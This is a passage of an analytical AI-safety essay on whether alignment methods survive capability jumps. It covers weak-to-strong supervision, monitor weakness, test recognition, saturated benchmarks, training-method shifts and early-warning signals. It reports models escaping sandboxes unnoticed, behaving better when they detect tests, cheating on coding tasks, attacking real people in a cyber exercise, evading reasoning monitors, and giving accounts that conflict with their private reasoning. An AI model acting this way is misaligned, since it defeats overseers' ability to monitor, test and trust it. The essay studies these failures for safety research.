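A model that keeps recovering the same share of the gap can still fall further short of its ceiling. If the ceiling in the example rises from 80 to 96 and the model still recovers half the gap, its score rises from 70 to 78, but its shortfall grows from 10 points to 18.

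One remedy rewarded the strong model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The remedy can only work where the strong model's own answer is the one its supervisor would have wanted, and these experiments gave the models no incentive to mislead anyone.

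The chess experiments also help to distinguish a sudden gain from a large one. Burns and colleagues tried training in stages, with the weakest model labelling examples for a slightly stronger one, which then labelled examples for the next. Accuracy kept rising with the size of the final model, whereas it had flattened out when the weakest model labelled examples for the final model directly. Training in stages helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and, in early trials, not at all with predicting preferences.

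So for chess, at least, the same total gain was easier to supervise in several steps. A developer may still be able to do this after a sudden gain by training smaller versions of the new model to serve as the steps. That would be harder if the gain came from an ability that the smaller versions did not have at all.

### What later work found

In later theoretical work, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) derive the strong model's expected improvement from its disagreement with its supervisor. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the strong model inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest.

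This suggests that a capability gain could backfire. A model that became very good at predicting its human judges could also learn their mistakes and produce whatever they would approve. Burns and colleagues found instead that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors. But they warned that their students may not have learned how to imitate a weak model, whereas future models will probably know human behaviour well.

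Collecting more labels doesn't necessarily help. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student models in the 2023 experiments often improved at first, then got worse within a single pass through the weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites larger experiments in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the benefit, even when the teacher and student were far apart in capacity.

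*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) measured how the gap between supervisor and student affects alignment training. A supervisor with 7 billion parameters improved a student of the same size considerably more than a supervisor with 1.5 billion did. The larger supervisor was probably also the better judge, so this comparison doesn't isolate the gap's effect. Stronger students also made better use of weak supervision, with a larger improvement from 3 to 7 billion parameters than from 1.5 to 3 billion.

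Supervision might also fail abruptly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) recounts a 2025 proof by Wu and Sahai that a simplified linear system can go from learning successfully to guessing at random. Nobody has shown that language models have such a threshold.

### When the monitor is weaker than the model

Developers also need judges while a model is working. They now typically have one frontier model monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than they expected.

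According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best model AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't help with a task the model completes without writing any, so a developer who had relied on the six-minute limit would have found it out of date after one new model.

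AISI also asked models to try to escape from a sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all trials, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of them (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor still caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

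Both of these changes would weaken monitoring even if they were gradual. A sudden change is worse because developers may still be using a monitor they chose for the previous model.

### Tests that the model recognises

A behavioural test can mislead if the model behaves well only because it has detected the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it detects a test and in 10% otherwise. If it detects 30% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 7.3%. If a later version detects 95%, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. Developers would see a drop of four-fifths, although the model would behave exactly as before in real use.

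Current models very often consider whether they are being tested. In 96% of cases in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, 凤凰网 reports. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview privately considered this in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) note in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that it did so most in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical conduct. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not establish a trend.

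Anthropic's later figures are easier to compare. Investigators examine a model's internal activity during each audit transcript, and a judge model scores how much awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. The share of transcripts with a high score was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

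*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large and can appear between one version and the next. The experiment used a programming task that deliberately included an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

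Fable 5.2 also hardly cheated in most of the other traps, and peralice briefly thought Anthropic might have solved the problem. But the model still exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task that nobody had built as a trap. The investigation took only a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

OpenAI's results suggest something different. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. Peralice's added line also mentioned what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had an effect.

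A model can make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. During an AISI cybersecurity exercise with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the exercise. It took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

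In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its good answers about a situation therefore did not reliably predict what it would do in that situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested.

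A model's recognition that it is being tested can spoil a test even if it develops slowly, but developers can then measure its effect over several versions and correct for it. If it appears between two versions, they can easily mistake the resulting fall in measured misbehaviour for better alignment. This recognition can rise quickly. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never showing it to nearly matching American ones within a few months. The evaluator Apollo Research (2026) also expects more capable models to be better at hiding it.

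Observing models in real use avoids some of this difficulty, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests. But models may react to monitoring too. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told they were being monitored.

### Scores at the top of the range

Some safety policies require stronger safeguards once a model passes a threshold of dangerous ability. This depends on tests that are neither far too easy nor far too hard. The S-shaped formula behind the capability index shows what happens when a model outgrows a test. If every question has the same difficulty and a equals 1, the expected results on 100 questions are:

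| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 3 | 95% | 5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.03 |

A gain from 0 to 3 removes 45 wrong answers, while an equal gain from 5 to 8 removes less than one. A model slightly above the level the test can measure would usually get the same score as one far above it.

METR's time horizons had this problem early in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do nearly all the tasks (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). More than eight months later, METR published a version with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Even then, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR wrote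 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

When a threshold depends on expert judgement, it is hard to know what result would cross it. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, specialists wrote reports with Mythos 5.2's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to specify what result would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would catch a step change in advance.

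A near-perfect score on a saturated test still shows that a model has passed any lower threshold, but not how far past it the model is. After a large gain, developers may therefore apply safeguards meant for a model just past the threshold. With gradual progress, some models would score within the test's useful range, and developers could learn from them how scores relate to real danger. A sudden gain could take the next model from below that range to above it, and developers would then need time to build and validate a harder test.

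### A record with no opportunities in it

There is a simple way to estimate what a clean record, such as the one Anthropic cited for its earlier models, is worth. If a model has had n comparable chances to do something harmful and has never done it, then with 95% confidence its true rate is below about

3 / n

because a model with a higher rate would have done it at least once in more than 95% of such records. A clean record over 300,000 tasks would put the rate below 0.001%. But the calculation should count only tasks in which the model had the ability and the opportunity to do harm. If there were 300 of those, the limit is 1%. If there were none, the record gives no limit at all, and a model that can't break into a company's network will have a perfect record of not doing so.

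Whether the gain is sudden matters more for this assumption than for the other three. A model that is inclined to do something harmful and slowly becomes able to do it will probably fail a few times first, for example by setting off an alarm halfway through a break-in. Those failures show up in its record while they are still fairly harmless. A model that gains the whole ability at once could succeed on its first attempt.

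Gradual progress does not guarantee a warning either, because a model that could judge its own chances might wait until it was likely to succeed.

### Stronger models as judges and safety researchers

More capable models could also help to repair these methods, with each generation helping developers check the next. In Burns and colleagues' language experiments, students with better supervisors recovered a larger share of the gap. GPT-4o caught most of a stronger model's systematic cheating when it could read that model's reasoning, and AI agents have already devised training methods that reduced several known alignment failures.

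This works only if the models that developers already trust improve as fast as the one they are checking. Suppose a capability index rises 12 points a year, a new model arrives every three months, and developers use each model to check its successor. The judge is then always 3 points behind. If the next model comes out 6 points above the trend, the judge is 9 points behind. The new model can't close the gap by checking itself, because developers don't yet know whether to trust it. If they manage to verify it anyway, it can become the judge for its successor, and the gap may return to normal. A lasting doubling in the rate of progress, with no change in the release schedule, would leave the judge 6 points behind every time. (How large a gap a judge can tolerate is unknown.)

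AI assistance also speeds up the development of the models that need checking. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Safety research would have to speed up by a similar factor to keep pace.

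Safety research may get less help from AI models, because much of it depends on judgement rather than on answers that a program can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some safety work is easier to automate, such as reducing a failure that researchers can already measure, but a sudden gain is most dangerous when it brings failures that nobody has learned to measure.

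An AI model that does safety research has to be trustworthy as well as capable. When AISI tested Mythos Preview with records of apparent sabotage, the model sometimes continued sabotage it had already reasoned about. In 65% of those cases, its private reasoning conflicted with the account it gave users, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI does not know why, and until someone does, developers would have to check the model's safety research with the weaker judges it was supposed to replace.

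## Can a new training method break alignment without a jump in test scores?

An alignment method can stop working while capability scores rise smoothly, if developers change how a model gets its abilities. Suppose two models score the same on a programming benchmark, but one learned by imitating human programmers and the other by trial and error against an automatic grader. The first will seldom rewrite a failing test to make it pass, because programmers seldom do that in the code it imitates. Nothing in the second model's training discourages this unless the grader penalises it. A developer who had only worked with the first kind of model could not tell from the scores that the second might rewrite tests.

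New training methods and higher test scores usually arrive together, as they did with reasoning models, so it is hard to tell which caused a particular alignment problem.

### From imitation to checkable tasks

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that today's language models owe most of their good behaviour to imitation. In pretraining, a model that sees the letter "a" come next becomes more likely to produce "a" in the same place, so what it observes turns directly into what it does. By contrast, a person who sees a stranger queuing for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but joins it only if they want some.

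A base model therefore has essentially no goal of its own. It takes on the habits and aims of the people whose writing it continues, and kindness in human writing is usually sincere. Early alignment work could rely on this instead of having to create good behaviour from nothing.

Training on human preferences then selected among the behaviours that pretraining had supplied. Byrnes describes this training as light, often with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. When developers apply more of it, the model starts producing nonsense that happens to get high scores from the network used in place of human raters. That makes the model less capable, so too much of this training has been more of a nuisance than a danger.

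Raters cannot tell reliable kindness from kindness that lasts only until betrayal would benefit the model, so training on their ratings does not favour one over the other. Suppose 40% of a base model's behaviour is the first kind, 1% is the second, and 59% is rude or incoherent. If training removes the 59%, the first two shares grow to about 97.6% and 2.4%. The model seems transformed, but the ratio between the two kinds of kindness is still 40 to 1.

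Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks changed what training selects for. It rewards whatever passes the check, including lying and cheating if the grader misses them. Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share and shrink the reliable share. He accepts that better graders and closer supervision could reduce the damage, but doesn't know whether they could eliminate it. Alignment work at this stage came to depend on sound graders and on being able to read the model's reasoning.

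How much does the third stage matter if the first still supplies most of the ability? Byrnes offers some admittedly invented figures for the chance that a model produces a difficult proof:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 10⁴⁷ times |
| After training on preferences | 1% | 10 times |
| After training on checkable tasks | 30% | 30 times |

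Counted in factors of ten, pretraining provides 47 out of about 49.5, or 95% of the improvement. Byrnes estimates 99% for current models. But this way of counting can make harmful later training look harmless. If a model takes a reckless shortcut in 1% of its attempts, later training that multiplies the odds by 30 raises that rate to 23%.

The reward hacking that followed the first reasoning models fits Byrnes's account. Claude models later cheated less, which shows that developers can at least partly offset the effect.

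### The system Byrnes expects

Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence. He expects it to come from a different kind of AI, which he calls brain-like AGI, that uses reinforcement learning and planning with no direct imitation. It would learn about people much as it learned about anything else in its surroundings, and it would want whatever its reward function trained it to want. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make such a system care about people. Byrnes thinks one is possible because he believes the human brain has an equivalent, which might take dozens to hundreds of lines of code to write.

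The system would also keep learning while it worked. Byrnes breaks this kind of learning into generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building further ideas on them. Human science works this way, and it has gone far beyond what our ancestors knew without any change in the basic design of the brain. An AI that did the same would keep discovering new options and new ways of seeing its situation. Even if its developers had aligned it well at release, they would be running a different system a year later.

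This gives Soares's sharp left turn a specific cause that doesn't require a sudden jump in test scores. Byrnes would bet that the transition takes longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

Supervision would also become harder. If an AI has spent six months developing a company's strategy, a weaker AI cannot judge one of its decisions in isolation, because it lacks the six months of learning behind that decision. Checking one decision in a thousand could take almost as much work as redoing the project.

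Byrnes extends the argument to language models in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026). He thinks they will probably continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation, in which case they will never go far beyond human knowledge. If developers instead find a way to make them learn from consequences, he thinks the models will lose the protection that imitation gave them.

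### The case for continuity

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied to *Foom & Doom 2* that alignment methods should carry over better than it suggests. He and Byrnes had argued about MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that mastered board games and Atari games by reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks MuZero and language models are wildly different for alignment. Greenblatt agrees they may differ a lot, but thinks training on human feedback, interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings) and methods for controlling untrusted models would transfer from one to the other. If something like MuZero made a comeback, he would expect developers to build it around a language model and build weaker versions first.

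Greenblatt also points out that the move from game-playing agents to language models caused no huge break in benchmark trends. This supports his view that capabilities will develop smoothly, but it also shows that a change of method Byrnes considers enormous for alignment can occur without such a break.

So far, developers have added each new method to a pretrained language model rather than starting over without one. Most people in the field seem to expect this to continue. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance treat language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026) wanted to revisit the question after finding that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become surprisingly capable but still behaved in a friendly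 way and accepted correction.

One explanation for this success is that a pretrained model already contains human ideas such as "helpful" and "harmless", so a little further training is enough to select a character that fits them. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* gives this explanation but doubts that it will hold for superintelligence. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 essay suggested that it might, because a model that started out as an imitation of humans could have human-like goals even if reinforcement learning taught it to pursue consequences. But the commenter also thought that developers would probably make the model ruthless by accident unless they were lucky or really knew what they were doing.

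Experience with language models is good evidence that developers can add a large amount of reinforcement learning without destroying a model's character. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if imitation no longer supplied that character, since nobody has built a comparably capable system without imitation. Byrnes's prediction about brain-like AGI is hard to test for the same reason. His claim about language models is easier to test. If he is right, models trained with more reinforcement learning should behave worse when they think they won't be caught, provided developers put the same effort into aligning them.

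### Learning after release

Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills throughout a system's existence. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that most current AI systems lack this ability; for example, a language model does not remember earlier conversations unless it has some added form of memory. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that no frontier model can learn by updating its own parameters while in use, though researchers have begun to explore ways to do this.

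Simpler versions already exist. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes systems that save useful memories and revise their own instructions, with a person approving the changes. These methods don't change the model's parameters, and people can inspect or reverse what the system has learned. According to the article, routine updates to a deployed model's parameters will probably come later, partly because companies would need to know that the updates had not damaged or poisoned the model.

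NVIDIA has published a research method that changes a model's parameters during use. S&P Global (2026) explains that the model keeps training itself to predict the text it is reading. This would not introduce the danger that most worries Byrnes, because the model still learns by prediction and not from rewards. Sakana AI, a research company, has trained a network that almost instantly turns a document into a small set of extra parameters for a language model. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, by which he means acquiring whole new ways of thinking and then building on them.

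*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that a model cannot learn by imitation how to keep learning. If a transformer were trained to predict every move of a program that is learning an Atari game over a million steps, and then frozen, it would have to reproduce with fixed parameters what the program achieved by changing its own in order to imitate the program's further progress. Byrnes also proposes an experiment on language models, which nobody has run. It would remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put a textbook on the subject in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not build on what it read, however long it reasoned, because it would have to make sense of the subject afresh with every new token.

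A commenter replied that a model could write explanations to itself and use them later, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to do this well. Automating AI research might not need much more, since many ideas in the field are still untried. Another commenter trained a small network to imitate a learning strategy for choosing between slot machines. The network trained on runs of 50 steps but kept learning successfully up to step 100. This is a real demonstration, although the strategy is far simpler than the learning Byrnes has in mind.

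OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view, because thousands of agents got well past existing human knowledge by sharing ideas with one another. It does not refute his view, since a program can check a mathematical proof but not a business strategy.

The dispute matters for alignment because supervisors can read what a model learns through notes but not what it learns through its parameters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that current testing depends on keeping training and deployment separate. Once a model learns from its users, a test result describes only the version that took the test. Users could also undo its alignment. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated on every piece of feedback,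 and even well-meaning users might make it forget its original training.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

A model that reasons in text has to compress its thinking into one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 16 bits of information, while the network's hidden state, its internal working at that moment, consists of hundreds of numbers or more. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes Coconut, a version of GPT-2 that researchers altered to pass on its hidden state instead of text. It almost always did better than a GPT-2 trained to reason in writing, but on one logic test both scored 98.8%. Someone who looked only at those scores would not have known that Coconut's reasoning had become unreadable.

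A looped transformer makes a smaller change, sending each token through the same layers several times before producing any output. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of such models called Ouro. An Ouro model with 2.6 billion parameters runs 48 layers four times, and another open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, runs 22 layers twice (Raschka, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*).

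The largest reported example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI used looping in part of the model, and safety experts feared that it would speed up the loss of readable reasoning. OpenAI has not confirmed the report, though Raschka thinks it is very likely true. He notes that Astra is still a reasoning model and writes out intermediate steps.

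A design allows more unreadable reasoning if its hidden state doesn't have to pass through text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a measure from Google DeepMind, roughly the longest chain of computation that doesn't go through something people can read. Counting only layers, an ordinary model with 44 layers has a depth of 44, however much it writes. Nanbeige, which runs 22 layers twice, also has a depth of 44. But if a 44-layer model passed its hidden state along for 100 steps without writing anything, its depth would be 4,400. Pachocki has said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is much closer to an ordinary transformer than to Coconut.

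Monitoring got harder with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mainly in tests that instructed them to try. Overall, though, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI alignment researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline in monitorability to the models' greater intelligence, not to "architecture changes".

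Astra is therefore weak evidence that a new architecture broke a safeguard. Its test scores are also inconclusive. Astra was only modestly ahead on a combined index of programming tests, but on ARC-AGI-3, a set of logic puzzles, it scored 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A better check would compare Astra with ordinary transformers on tasks that allow no written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks and could serve as a baseline. A result far above the trend for those models would suggest that the architecture was responsible, while a result on the trend would make Korbak's explanation more plausible.

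### What would count as independence from the method

To show that an alignment method works regardless of how a model gets its abilities, researchers would have to vary the training while holding capability constant. They could train two copies of a base model to the same score, one by imitating human-written solutions and the other by reinforcement learning against a grader. They would then give both copies the same alignment training and compare their behavior in situations that training did not cover. If the copy trained by reinforcement learning behaved worse, reinforcement learning would be the cause, since the scores were equal. Repeating the comparison with more and more reinforcement learning would show whether the alignment method eventually fails.

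Continual learning would need a longer test, in which researchers let a model learn new subjects for weeks without further alignment training and check whether it still behaves well when it uses options it discovered itself. A monitoring method would have to catch misbehaviour even when the model wrote no reasoning. Developers would also have to disclose how much reasoning their designs let a model do without writing it down.

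Current tests mostly measure whether good behaviour extends to new situations, not to new ways of training. OpenAI created some of its alignment tests for Astra only after it had trained the model, so they are a fairer check of how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Researchers could also try alignment methods on small agents trained without any human text, which would be closer to the system Byrnes fears. But an agent that only plays games has little opportunity to be honest or dishonest.

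## Could a coming jump be detected in advance?

If developers knew that a model was about to gain an ability, they could build a harder test, restrict access or stop the training run first. Researchers have proposed many warning signs, some based on the scores of smaller models and others on measurements inside a network as it trains. It matters a great deal whether a prediction was made in advance, meaning that it was written down before the event, or retrospectively, by someone who already knew when the ability appeared and searched the saved data for a sign of it.

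### Predicting from smaller models

Extrapolation works well once models have begun to improve at a task. OpenAI has forecast a model's scores on such tasks from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Extrapolation is much harder when every existing model still scores at chance, because those scores look the same whether the ability will appear in the next model or the tenth.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information out of models that are still guessing. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. Their procedure runs that pattern backwards:

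1. Take a series of checkpoints from a small model, all of which still guess on the test.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of practice data, from a few hundred examples upwards.
3. For each amount of data, find the pretraining loss E at which scores start to rise. The formula is score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing and A is how steeply scores climb.
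4. Fit a curve, the "emergence law", to show how E depends on the number of examples D: E = k × (log D)^α + C.
5. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The value of E there is the prediction for models without fine-tuning.

Suppose scores start to rise at a loss of 2.2 with 4,000 examples and at a loss of 2.1 with 400. If α is 1, the curve predicts that with five examples they will start to rise at a loss of about 1.91.

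Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the stronger checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could have predicted the jump. Measured in training compute, the lead was 4.3 times on MMLU, 3.9 on the GSM8K word problems, 2.3 on a grammar test and 1.9 on common-sense questions. If a developer's largest training run grows fourfold each year, a fourfold lead gives a year's warning and a twofold lead gives six months.

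The larger models already existed, so these were not advance predictions. The law used only the small model, which makes the result stronger than a signal picked out afterwards. But Snell and colleagues compared formulas on the same four tests, so they knew the answers when they judged which formula worked best.

Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. The law's one real forecast was that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this without a larger model trained on the same data.

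The method also relies on pretraining loss to measure a model's strength. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, so an emergence law would have predicted similar performance from both and missed the jump to reasoning models. Snell and colleagues warn that their predictions may not transfer to models trained in a different way.

Related tasks might also help developers predict a jump. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters acquire skills in much the same order, even across model families and training data. The study also predicted how models would learn some composite tasks without testing them on those tasks. It did this by comparing the models' internal representations of those tasks with their representations of related ones. If the order is stable, a developer could use it to notice when a model acquires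 a skill earlier than expected. However, the order doesn't show when a skill will appear, and it can't include a skill that no model has yet shown.

### Signs inside the network

A progress measure is a quantity inside a network that changes smoothly before behaviour changes abruptly. Nanda and colleagues took two such measurements of their grokking network, one with only its five important frequencies and one without them. Both changed steadily before performance on unseen sums jumped. But they learned which frequencies mattered by analysing the network after training, so someone watching the run live would not have known what to measure.

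The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids this problem because it requires no knowledge of the mechanism. It measures how much freedom a network has to change its parameters without getting worse. Take all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above the current loss, and call their volume V. As ε shrinks towards zero, V shrinks roughly as

V ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the LLC. If λ is 1, halving ε halves the volume. If λ is 5, halving ε cuts the volume to a thirty-second. A low value therefore means that many small changes make no difference, which usually indicates a simpler solution.

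In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages, using the points where the LLC curve levelled off as boundaries. Four stages matched changes in the model. It learned which tokens commonly follow each other in the first, learned longer common phrases in the second, and formed the two kinds of attention head needed for induction over the next two. They found no significant change in the fifth.

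This is good evidence that the LLC tracks real changes, but not that it gives warning of them. Researchers can recognise a plateau only after the curve has left it. In the smallest networks studied in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026), the LLC changed at the same time as behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

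Billa had more success with a measure of how many independent directions a network's internal representations use. On eight artificial tasks, this number fell sharply early in training and then recovered. The low point always came before the network could do the hard tasks, but there was no such gap for the easy ones. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the low point came about 49,000 steps before the model could handle a logic test, although that test had only 26 questions.

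The perfect record on hard tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the small networks the fall happened within the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task. It was therefore almost certain to come before anything they learned later. Billa acknowledges that the measure does not show when one ability will arrive relative to another.

### The bifurcation signal

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal that needs neither labelled data nor a known mechanism. A bifurcation is a point at which one stable state gives way to several. Yang attaches a simple clustering model to a network's internal states, with cluster centres that can sit together at the average or spread apart. The centres become unstable at the average once the clustering model's precision β, which sets how finely it separates points, exceeds

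β_c = 1 ÷ (largest variance of the internal states in any direction)

A ratio β/β_c above 1 means that the internal states have spread out enough to start forming groups.

In a grokking experiment with three seeds, the ratio passed 1 at about step 37, and the network generalised at about step 8,900. Yang counts this as roughly 8,400 steps of warning. But the crossing came at almost the same step whatever the strength of the weight decay, while the wait for generalisation ranged from 8,900 to 147,000 steps. Networks with no weight decay also crossed at step 36, and none had generalised when their runs ended at step 50,000. The crossing alone therefore gives no useful estimate of whether or when the jump will come. Yang's prediction also uses the weight decay, through a formula fitted to the same experiments.

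Yang also tested the ratio on networks learning to recognise images. After a change to the training settings, the ratio moved away from its normal course at epoch 2, eight epochs before the quality of the network's groupings did. Yang notes that this result rests on one seed per condition and on thresholds chosen afterwards. One altered network ended up worse than normal and another better, so an early difference in the ratio did not predict whether the final result would be better or worse.

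### Why hindsight misleads

Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs inside networks is retrospective. Researchers typically study a finished mechanism, then look for traces of it in earlier checkpoints.

A researcher who checks enough measurements for early signs of a jump will find some by coincidence. Suppose an ability appears at step 10,000 of training, and the researcher looks through 200 internal measurements for any that changed sharply in the previous 1,000 steps. If each has a 5% chance of doing so by coincidence, about ten will look like warnings. The researcher could report the best of them as giving 1,000 steps' notice, but in the next training run it would again have only a 5% chance of changing at the right time.

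Looking only at runs in which the ability appeared also hides every false alarm. For example, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) describes an internal measure that seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning of grokking. Howe then wrote down the rule and tried it on new runs, where it raised alarms in networks that never generalised. The measure had mostly been detecting a change Howe had made to the training.

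### Forecasts that came first

Howe did successfully forecast the appearance of induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which depends on two attention heads working in turn. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the first head began to form. The training loss ranked the runs just as accurately, but typically only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

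Howe derived a rule from these runs that induction will appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the first head reaches a certain strength. Howe published the rule before training any new networks. It was right for all 10 wider networks and for 9 of 10 networks trained on a different language. It raised no false alarms in six networks that could not learn induction.

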